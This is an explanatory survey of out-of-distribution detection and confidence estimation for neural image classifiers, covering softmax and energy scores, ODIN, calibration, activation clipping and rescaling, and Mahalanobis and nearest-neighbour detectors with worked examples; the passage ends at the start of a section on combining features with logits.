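# Out-of-distribution detection and confidence estimation in deep neural networks: what the methods measure

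## What do confidence and out-of-distribution mean?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the examples a machine-learning model learned from. Confidence estimation is the task of giving each of a model's outputs a number that should be higher when the output deserves more trust. Engineers want both because a neural network produces an output for any input of the right format, whether or not the input makes sense for its task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without some extra check, the classifier labels the selfie as a food. In a car or a hospital, the same behaviour can hurt someone, so designers would rather hand such cases to a person.

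### From photograph to label

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. A photograph x enters as a long list of pixel values. Successive layers transform the list, and the last inner layer holds a vector of some hundreds or thousands of activations, the *features* of the photograph. A final layer forms one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the *logits*, raw numbers that may be negative or large. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

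p(cat) = exp(z_cat) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog))

Here z_cat and z_dog are the two logits. With logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax gives about 0.95 and 0.05, and the network returns cat, the class with the larger value. With a thousand classes, the formula is the same except that the denominator has a thousand terms.

The classifier cannot output "neither", because softmax divides a total of one among the known classes. One of the two always gets at least half, and the last step always selects a class. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so values of −6 and −9 also give 0.95 for cat, though both are low. This design suits what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. When the assumption fails, the output may look no different. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution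 Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its largest softmax value averaged 91%.

### What counts as a different distribution

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples. For the cat-dog network, it might be photographs that pet owners took on clear days, each with its correct label. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. Inputs from this source are in-distribution, and inputs from any other source are OOD. Whether a picture is OOD therefore depends on where it came from, which may not be clear from the picture itself.

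Papers differ on how different the other source has to be. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls test data OOD whenever its joint distribution differs from the training one. By this definition, photographs from an animal shelter with 80% cats are OOD for a network whose training set had 50%, even if no single photograph looks unusual. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, uses a much stricter definition, in which practically all of the new distribution must lie where the training distribution has practically no probability. For a network trained on animal pictures, pictures of cars meet this stricter definition, but pictures of dogs in a light mist may not.

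The kind of difference from the training data matters more than its size. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change, for example because of fog or a hospital's new scanner, but each still belongs to a known class, and the rule linking inputs to labels, P(y | x), stays the same. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also includes breeds of a known animal that were absent from the training data. Under *new-class shift*, which many papers call semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the network was never given, so every available label is wrong. Under *concept shift*, the rule itself changes, as when doctors revise the definition of a disease and a scan once labelled healthy is now labelled ill. Tamang and colleagues group new classes and changed rules together, since P(y | x) changes in both. The two need different remedies,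 though, because after a concept shift one of the available labels is still correct. The scans may also look exactly as they did before, in which case inspecting the inputs could not reveal the change.

Researchers divide new-class inputs into *near OOD*, which resemble the training data, and *far OOD*, which do not. For a network that tells apes from bears, Jaeger and colleagues count a meerkat as near and a house number as far. Zhang and colleagues found no clear division by meaning for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They instead grouped sets of outside images by how well the detectors of the time did on them, and counted the harder sets as near.

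Statisticians had practised *outlier detection* for decades before any of this. An outlier detector has a whole collection at hand and picks out the members that differ from the majority. An OOD detector, as Yang and colleagues explain, takes its reference from the training data and then judges inputs that arrive later. The results can disagree. A hairless cat among ten thousand furry ones is an outlier, yet it is a genuine draw from the training distribution. If a hospital replaces all its scanners, every new image is OOD and none stands out from the rest. (*Open-set recognition*, another term in this literature, is close to OOD detection for classifiers; its tests usually hold back some classes of a single dataset to play the unknowns.)

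### Four photographs

Suppose the training photographs show only cats and dogs, all in clear weather, and the finished network receives four new pictures.

| Photograph | In-distribution? | Does a correct answer exist? | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | Yes | Yes, "cat" | "Cat", with high confidence |
| A curled-up animal, face hidden, that could be either | Yes | Yes, but the picture does not settle which | About half for each class, or a request for help |
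| A dog in fog | No (covariate shift) | Yes, "dog" | "Dog", as long as the dog is recognisable |
| An airplane | No (new-class shift) | No | No label at all |

The photograph of the curled-up animal is in-distribution because owners' photographs include many like it. It creates *label uncertainty*, which is doubt about which known class is correct. More training photographs would not resolve this doubt, because the animal's face is hidden in this one.

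People disagree about whether the picture of the dog in fog should count as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still a dog, and they count such pictures as in-distribution when they evaluate detectors. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed even when the labels stay the same, and that a detector should catch those. Thick enough fog would be such a shift. Yang and colleagues allow for a stricter policy in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want to reject anything that deviates from the training data. For an ordinary pet classifier, the sensible policy seems to depend on whether the dog is still visible, which can't be determined just from knowing that the picture came from a different source.

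### Three questions

A user who asks whether to trust the network may be asking any of three questions, which are easier to tell apart if each has a name.

The *source question* asks for P(OOD | x), the probability that x came from another distribution. Bayes' rule spells out what an answer requires:

P(OOD | x) = π · p_out(x) / (π · p_out(x) + (1 − π) · p_in(x))

In this formula, p_in(x) is the probability density of x under the training distribution, p_out(x) is its density among OOD inputs, and π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD when the model is in use. Training data only provide information about p_in(x). Because p_out(x) and π describe inputs that may not have been collected yet, any detector has to make assumptions about them, explicitly or implicitly. Some papers use a narrower definition. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), for example, defines the target as the probability that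 the true label lies outside the known set. For the dog in fog, the broad definition gives a value near one and the narrow definition gives a value near zero.

The *error question* asks for P(ŷ ≠ y | x), where ŷ is the label the network returns and y the true one. An input from a new class guarantees an error, so the probability splits into two parts:

P(ŷ ≠ y | x) = P(new class | x) + P(known class, but ŷ ≠ y | x)

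A perfect answer to the narrow source question would supply the first part and leave the second, which covers every ordinary mistake, untouched.

The answer to the *condition question* is P(ŷ = y | c), the share of correct answers over all inputs under a condition c such as fog. It equals one minus the average of P(ŷ ≠ y | x, c), the probability from the error question, over those inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Someone who labels 1,000 typical foggy photographs and finds 820 correct answers can estimate the share as 0.82. One foggy photograph is not enough to estimate it, because it doesn't show what the others look like.

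The four pictures show that the source and error questions can have different answers. The clear cat is unlikely to be OOD and unlikely to be misclassified, while the airplane is almost certain to be both. The curled-up animal is almost certainly in-distribution, yet even the best possible classifier would be wrong about half the time on pictures like it. The dog in fog is OOD, but if the network can handle mist, its answer is almost certainly right. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base their critique of the field on the difference between uncertainty about which known label fits and uncertainty about where the input came from.

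Engineers of safety-critical systems make a similar division. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They use one monitor for the operating conditions, another for images unlike the training data and a third for signs that the network itself has failed. Only 7,868 of 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, fell within the range of positions and angles the designers had specified for a landing approach. An image could therefore resemble the training data and still show a situation the system was never meant to handle. The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the approved range. It does not measure how accurate the network is within that range, which is the condition question.

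### From a score to an alarm

Nearly every method in this field reduces an input to a single number s(x), a *confidence score*, commonly the largest softmax value. To build a detector, an engineer picks a threshold τ. The detector accepts the input if s(x) is at least τ and raises an alarm otherwise. (Some papers use scores that are high for unusual inputs instead.) The engineer may want the alarm to flag inputs from a different source or inputs the network misclassifies, and the procedure is the same for both.

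Suppose the cat-dog network gives these scores to six photographs:

| Photograph | Score | Source | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99 | In-distribution | Right |
| Clear dog | 0.95 | In-distribution | Right |
| Airplane | 0.90 | OOD | Wrong |
| Dog in fog | 0.70 | OOD | Right |
| Curled-up animal | 0.55 | In-distribution | Wrong |
| Fox | 0.52 | OOD | Wrong |

The usual measure of a detector is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group that passes the threshold against the share of the other group that passes, at every threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, the area is also the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. A score that is no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For example, three in-distribution and three OOD photographs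 make nine pairs. The clear cat and the clear dog each outscore all three OOD pictures, while the curled-up animal outscores only the fox. The in-distribution picture scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

*FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when τ is set so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. With only three in-distribution pictures, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so τ can be no higher than 0.55. It then also accepts the airplane and the dog in fog, two of the three OOD pictures, so FPR95 is two thirds. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the OOD inputs as the positive group. Taken literally, this makes FPR95 the share of in-distribution inputs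 that the detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD ones, which is one third for the six photographs. The AUROC is 0.78 under either convention, but two papers' FPR95 figures are comparable only if both use the same one.

The same six scores can also be sorted by whether the answer was right. The correct answers have scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and the wrong ones 0.90, 0.55 and 0.52. Eight of the nine pairs are in the proper order, so the AUROC is 0.89. The only change is that the dog in fog and the curled-up animal have swapped groups. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system keep the two tasks separate, using one score and threshold to decide whether the input is in-distribution and a second pair to decide whether to trust the label.

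The practice of using one number to detect both errors and OOD inputs goes back to a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They treated the two tasks as related problems and tried the largest softmax value on each. For a network that sorts small colour images into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the AUROC was 0.93 for telling right answers from wrong ones and 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. The raw values were a poor guide on their own, since the largest softmax value still averaged 80% on wrong answers. A score can rank inputs well without *calibration*, the separate property that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time.

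The two results were further apart when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network that labels parts of speech, trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. Using the largest softmax value to detect the network's mistakes gave an AUROC of 0.96. Using it to distinguish words in weblogs from words in the newspaper gave an AUROC of 0.61, not far above chance. The weblogs were close in style to newspaper prose, and the largest softmax value on them still averaged 93%.

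## What do a network's output scores measure?

The largest softmax value is one of several confidence scores computed directly from the logits. Because a network already produces logits for every input, an engineer can add such a score to a trained model with almost no extra computation and without retraining it. The scores differ in which part of the information in the logits they use.

### Four scores from the same logits

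Write z_1, …, z_K for an input's logits, one per class, and p_1, …, p_K for its softmax values. Four common scores are:

maximum softmax probability = max_k p_k

entropy = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k

maximum logit = max_k z_k

log-sum-exp = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability, so a detector uses negative entropy as the confidence score. The log-sum-exp is better known as the *energy score*. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) took the name from physics in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They defined energy as the negative of the log-sum-exp, so familiar inputs should have low energy.

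Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and rabbit gives one photograph the logits (4, 1, 0) and another the logits (10, 7, 6).

| Score | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 7, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 10 |
| Log-sum-exp | 4.07 | 10.07 |

Each logit is six higher for the second photograph than for the first. This multiplies every exponential by about 403, a factor that cancels when softmax divides by their sum. The softmax probabilities and their entropy therefore do not depend on the overall level of the logits, while the log-sum-exp rises by exactly six.

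Entropy and the maximum softmax probability usually agree on how to rank inputs by confidence, and with two classes they always do. With three classes, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but the second set has higher entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax values from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes. They got results very similar to those of the maximum.

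Liu and colleagues explain the weakness of softmax as a detector with an identity:

log(max_k p_k) = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful signal. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 network gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing the softmax score with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 across six sets of outside images from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92 on average and fell on two of the six sets, so most of the gain was at the single threshold used for FPR95.

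*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit as a score for datasets with large numbers of classes. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so an ordinary photograph may fit two of them equally well, with logits such as (10, 10, 0). Its maximum softmax probability is about 0.5, which may lead a detector to flag it as unfamiliar, even though its maximum logit is still 10.

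Replacing softmax with the maximum logit made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, where the average AUROC went from 0.901 to 0.902. The average rose from 0.85 to 0.87 on ImageNet and from 0.76 to 0.86 on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Much of the gain on Places365 came from computer-generated blobs, for which the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. For photographs of scene types missing from the training data, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, argue that the best score depends on how the trained network arranges its features, which varies with the architecture, the training method and the number of classes.

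Classifiers usually learn by minimising −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss depends only on the softmax values, so it is the same for the logits (4, 1, 0) as for (10, 7, 6), and it does not by itself explain why familiar inputs should have larger logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Once the correct class has the largest logit, this also tends to raise the log-sum-exp on training images.

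"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" describes the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this alignment. Adding a different constant to all the logits of each image would leave the loss and the predicted labels unchanged, but could put the energies in any order. Training often produces large logits on familiar images as a by-product, and experiments must determine how reliable this effect is.

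### ODIN: a high temperature and a small push

Before the energy score, Liang, Li and Srikant had found another way to get more out of softmax. Their method, ODIN, which they introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides all the logits by a number T, the *temperature*, before applying softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

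ODIN then computes how the largest of these values would change with each pixel. It shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the largest value and runs the altered picture through the network. The score is the largest softmax value for the altered picture, at the same temperature T. In the paper's leading example, T was 1,000 and ε was 0.0012.

At temperature T = 1, the maximum softmax probability depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, because the exponential makes the contribution of lower logits very small. At a very high temperature, the exponential is nearly linear, and the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Suppose two photographs produce the logits (4, 1, 0) and (6, 3.5, 0). The second has a smaller gap between its top two logits, 2.5 instead of 3, but a larger average gap, 4.25 instead of 3.5. At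 T = 1, the first photograph scores higher, 0.936 to 0.922. At T = 1,000, both scores are close to one third, and the second is slightly higher. Liang and colleagues found that average gaps tend to be larger for in-distribution images, so the high-temperature score separates them better from out-of-distribution images.

Softmax values depend only on the differences between logits, so the logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) get identical softmax values at every temperature. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a high temperature as transforming the softmax score back to the space of the logits, but this recovers only the differences between the logits, not their overall level.

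The change to the pixels works for a different reason. It raises the logarithm of the score by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradients, which are the rates at which that logarithm changes with each pixel. These gradients tend to be larger in absolute value for in-distribution images, so an in-distribution image tends to gain more than an outside image that started with the same score. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

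For a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops of images from the TinyImageNet dataset. In a harder test, Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as the unfamiliar images. ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% in that test.

Liang and colleagues achieved the 4.3% partly by choosing T and ε for each outside dataset using 1,000 images from that same dataset. An engineer who does not know what inputs a network will receive cannot do this. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much, but Zhang and colleagues list ODIN among the methods whose settings came from test samples, a practice that they say leads to overoptimistic results. A later version, *Generalized ODIN* (2020), chooses ε without any OOD data.

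### When 94% means 94%

A maximum softmax probability of 0.94 looks like a statement that the answer has a 94% chance of being right. Only *calibration* would justify this reading. Formally, it requires that for every p:

P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p

The usual measure of how far a network falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts labelled test inputs into bins by confidence and compares each bin's share of correct answers, acc_b, with its average confidence, conf_b. The ECE is the average difference, with each bin weighted by its share of the inputs:

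ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them (85%) are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Because the ECE uses only each bin's averages, a bin can add nothing to it even if confidence is too low for half the bin's answers and too high for the other half.

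In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that calibration had got worse as networks became more accurate. They linked this to greater model capacity and to changes in normalisation, which makes training more stable, and regularisation, which reduces overfitting. They tested networks that predate the now common use of transformers to classify images, so their finding may not hold for today's image classifiers.

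The remedy they recommended, *temperature scaling*, uses the same division by T as ODIN but with a much milder temperature and a different purpose. The engineer takes a trained network and a labelled validation set and picks the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability. In the notation of *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), this means minimising

−Σ_i log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)

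over the validation examples (x_i, y_i). If the network is overconfident, the best T is above one. With T = 2, for example, the top probability for the logits (4, 1, 0) drops from 0.94 to 0.74. Guo and colleagues called the method the simplest and fastest of those they compared, and often the most effective.

Dividing every logit by the same positive temperature T doesn't change the predicted label, because if z_cat is larger than z_dog, then z_cat/T is larger than z_dog/T. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that temperature scaling therefore cannot reduce accuracy. Platt scaling, an older method for two-class problems, also adds an offset, which can change the predicted label when the decision is close.

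Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within one input, but it can change how inputs rank by their highest softmax probability when there are more than two classes. For example, photographs with logits (4, 1, 0) and (6, 3.5, 0) score 0.936 and 0.922 at temperature T = 1, but 0.736 and 0.748 at T = 2. A temperature chosen for calibration can therefore alter a detector's AUROC. In an ImageNet comparison in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), temperature scaling raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.760 to 0.771 on near OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.876 on far ones.

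Good calibration and good ranking are nevertheless separate properties. A classifier that is right on 80% of its inputs and always reports a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose another classifier, also right 80% of the time, reports 0.60 whenever it is right and 0.55 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1 because it ranks every correct answer above every mistake, and a threshold between 0.55 and 0.60 would catch all its errors. Its confidence would still badly mislead anyone who took it literally, and its ECE is 0.43 with one bin for each value.

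Calibration also holds only for the mix of inputs on which it was measured. If the validation photographs show only cats, dogs and rabbits, the fitted temperature carries no information about airplanes, for which any confidence in those three classes is too high.

### Confidence far from the training data

A common type of neural network can become more confident as its inputs move away from the training data. These networks are built from *ReLU* units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in 2019 that such networks can produce arbitrarily high activations far from the training data, as *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) recounts. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem for softmax confidence.

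This happens because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes along a straight line. For example, if the cat logit in that region is 2α + 1 and the dog logit is 1.5α + 3, both equal 9 at α = 4, and softmax gives each class 0.5. At α = 10 the logits are 21 and 18, and cat gets 0.95. At α = 20 they are 41 and 33, and cat gets 0.9997. Unless the two steepest lines have exactly the same slope, the probability of one class approaches one as α grows.

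Scores that preserve the overall level of the logits do no better here. The maximum logit rises from 9 to 21 to 41, so a detector based on it would rate the most distant input as the most familiar. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because dividing the logits by a constant only makes the score rise more slowly with distance.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so no camera can produce an input arbitrarily far from the training photographs. The argument shows that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance from the training data, but it does not establish how confident a network will be about a real photograph of something unfamiliar. To find that out, Sun and colleagues examined the network's activations.

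One experiment measured activations in the last inner layer of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet pictures, the average activation was about the same in every unit. For plant photographs from iNaturalist, it varied widely from unit to unit, and a few units had sharp positive spikes, which can lead to large logits and high confidence.

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation partly causes the spikes. It rescales activations using averages and variances from the training data, which may be wrong for other images. When they used statistics from a batch of the plant pictures instead, the spikes disappeared and the AUROC of the energy score rose from 0.90 to nearly 1. A detector can't use this method because it requires a batch of images already known to be OOD. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations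 on the plant pictures, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

### Clipping and rescaling the features

Sun and colleagues' method, ReAct, caps large activations by replacing each feature h_j with min(h_j, c), then computes the logits and the energy score as usual. The limit c is typically the 90th percentile of activations on in-distribution data.

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do something that looks like the reverse. Their method, ASH, sets the smallest activations to zero, often 90% of them, and in one version, ASH-S, it enlarges the survivors. The multiplier is exp(r), where

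r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the surviving activations)

Xu and colleagues' method, SCALE, uses the same multiplier but applies it to every activation and removes none.

An invented example shows how opposite operations can have the same effect. Suppose a familiar photograph has the features (0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 0.7), an unfamiliar one has (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 5.0), and the largest logit is the sum of the features. ReAct caps each feature at 1, and the other methods count only the largest activation as surviving.

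| Treatment | Familiar photograph | Unfamiliar photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| ReAct | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Pruning without rescaling | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| ASH-S | 26.5 | 18.3 |
| SCALE | 84.3 | 23.9 |

Without ReAct, ASH-S or SCALE, the spike gives the unfamiliar photograph the larger logit. ReAct removes most of the spike and barely changes the familiar photograph's activations. ASH-S and SCALE leave the spike in place, but r is larger when the activations are spread more evenly. The familiar photograph's largest activation is less than a third of its total, so r is 3.2 and the multiplier is 24. The spike is over three quarters of the unfamiliar photograph's total, so r is 1.3 and the multiplier is under 4.

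Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this under simplifying assumptions. They model the activations as draws from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. If the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for in-distribution inputs, then r also tends to be higher for those inputs over some range of cut-off points.

All three papers tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On four sets of outside photographs, Sun and colleagues found that the energy score alone wrongly accepted an average of 58.4% (FPR95), ODIN 56.5% and ReAct 31.4%. ReAct's limit lowered classification accuracy from about 75% to 74%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the unclipped features to choose the label. Clipping at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th raised FPR95 to 74.6%, which is worse than no clipping. On the same four sets, Djurisic and colleagues reduced the average to 22.8%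 with ASH-S, and to 22.7% with a version that sets all the activations left after pruning to one constant.

Xu and colleagues tested SCALE on the OpenOOD v1.5 collections. It had an AUROC of 0.81 on near OOD images and 0.97 on far ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.89 for the energy score alone. Its accuracy stayed at 76.2%, because multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the logits in essentially the same order.

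The papers report conflicting results on whether pruning helps on its own. Djurisic and colleagues found that removing the lowest 60% of activations, without rescaling, reduced average FPR95 from 58.4% to 50.3%. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more. The two groups used different measures and some different outside images, which may account for the conflict. Both attribute most of the improvement to rescaling.

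SCALE in effect gives each input its own temperature, which is lower when the input's activations are evenly spread. The score therefore uses information from the features that the original logits do not show directly. But it is still a log-sum-exp, and it is higher for inputs that produce large logits for the known classes.

The output scores thus measure label uncertainty, which depends on how far the leading class is ahead of the others, and in some cases also the size of the logits. The maximum softmax probability and entropy measure only label uncertainty, and ODIN measures a variant of it. The maximum logit and the energy score add the size of the logits. Neither quantity estimates whether the input came from another source, and Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores of this kind across 14 ImageNet models. The curled-up animal whose face is hidden has nearly equal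 logits for cat and dog, so a softmax score flags it even though it is in-distribution. If an airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats, its dog logit can be large and far ahead of the rest, and all of these scores may then accept it.

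## What do distances between internal features measure?

The last step of a classifier loses information. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions while every logit stays the same. A detector that works on the features can use some of the lost information. Such detectors usually measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples.

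### The Mahalanobis detector

The best-known score of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run the training images through the finished network and record the feature vector f(x) of each. They then compute the average vector μ_c of every class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around their class averages. The confidence score is

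s(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after min_c is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* from the input to class c. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a class has its average at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the average, which is common, and the second is four, which is very rare.

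Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking it to softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance for every class, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The reverse doesn't follow, since a softmax classifier can be accurate with features that are far from Gaussian. As evidence that the assumption is reasonable, they found that choosing the class with the nearest average was about as accurate as using softmax. If the assumption holds, the score is also, up to constants, the log density of the input's features under the nearest class.

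In a test of a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, FPR95 was 67.5% with the maximum softmax probability, 45.5% with the distance alone, and 13.5% with ODIN. Lee and colleagues lowered it to 3.6% by changing the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers of the network.

### Directions that carry no signal

The Mahalanobis score often fails on near OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, measured an AUROC of only 0.75 for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outside images. To find out why, they split the squared distance into a sum over independent directions:

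squared distance = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

Here l_d is the input's deviation from the class average along direction d, and λ_d is the variance of the training features along that direction. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions.

Suppose 500 directions contain no information about whether an image is familiar. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, each of these directions adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so together they add about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32 across images. If the informative directions add an extra 10 to an unfamiliar image's squared distance, this random variation will usually hide the increase.

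The remedy, *relative Mahalanobis distance*, uses a second Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. The detector subtracts the distance under this Gaussian from the distance to each class. The two Gaussians are nearly the same in the uninformative directions, so the contributions from those directions nearly cancel for each image. The AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR pair and from 0.53 to 0.69 on a benchmark of DNA sequences.

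### The length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that variation in the length of feature vectors is another source of error. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their vectors would all have nearly the same length. In several widely used image classifiers, the lengths vary far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with short vectors tend to get small distances, whether they are familiar or not.

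Images of a single colour produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the Mahalanobis detector may accept them. Müller and Hein tested the detector on SwinV2, a vision transformer, using 17 sets of simple synthetic images like these. On 10 of the sets, it accepted at least 10% of the images.

They solve this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score. For example, the vectors (0.3, 0.4) and (3, 4) both become (0.6, 0.8). With this change, the SwinV2 detector passed all 17 tests. Across 44 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. FPR95 rose for three of the models, including two vision transformers whose vector lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts. For these two, there was no distortion to remove, and the division may have removed useful information.

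### Nearest neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) drops the Gaussian assumption, after a statistical test rejected it for the features of every class. The score is minus the distance from the input's normalised feature vector to the k-th nearest normalised feature vector from the training images. If k is 3 and the nearest training vectors are at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is −0.3.

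This distance r gives a rough estimate of density because k of the n training vectors lie within r of the input, so a larger r means that training vectors are sparser there. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r is equivalent to thresholding the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution, if OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where training features are rare. The proof thus relies on a specific guess about p_out, and it addresses the source question for features rather than images.

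On a normally trained ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score and 58.4% for the energy score. The energy score had a higher AUROC than the nearest-neighbour score, 0.86 to 0.84. Results also differed greatly between the sets of outside images. The nearest-neighbour detector accepted 11% of close-up photographs of textures and 78% of photographs of places, compared with 54% and 65% for the energy score.

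Normalisation was essential to these results. In another test by Sun and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour detector without it accepted almost every outside image. Part of the advantage over the original Mahalanobis score may therefore come from normalisation rather than from dropping the Gaussian assumption. Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 models supports this. Nearest neighbours did worse than the normalised Mahalanobis score, with an average FPR95 of 48.9% against 34.9%, so a Gaussian can be useful even when it fits the features imperfectly.

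### Combining features with logits

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *ViM* that scores based only on logits lose some of the variation in the features, while scores based only on features may ignore which class the input resembles. Class information matters when an unfamiliar plant or animal differs only in small details from a known one.

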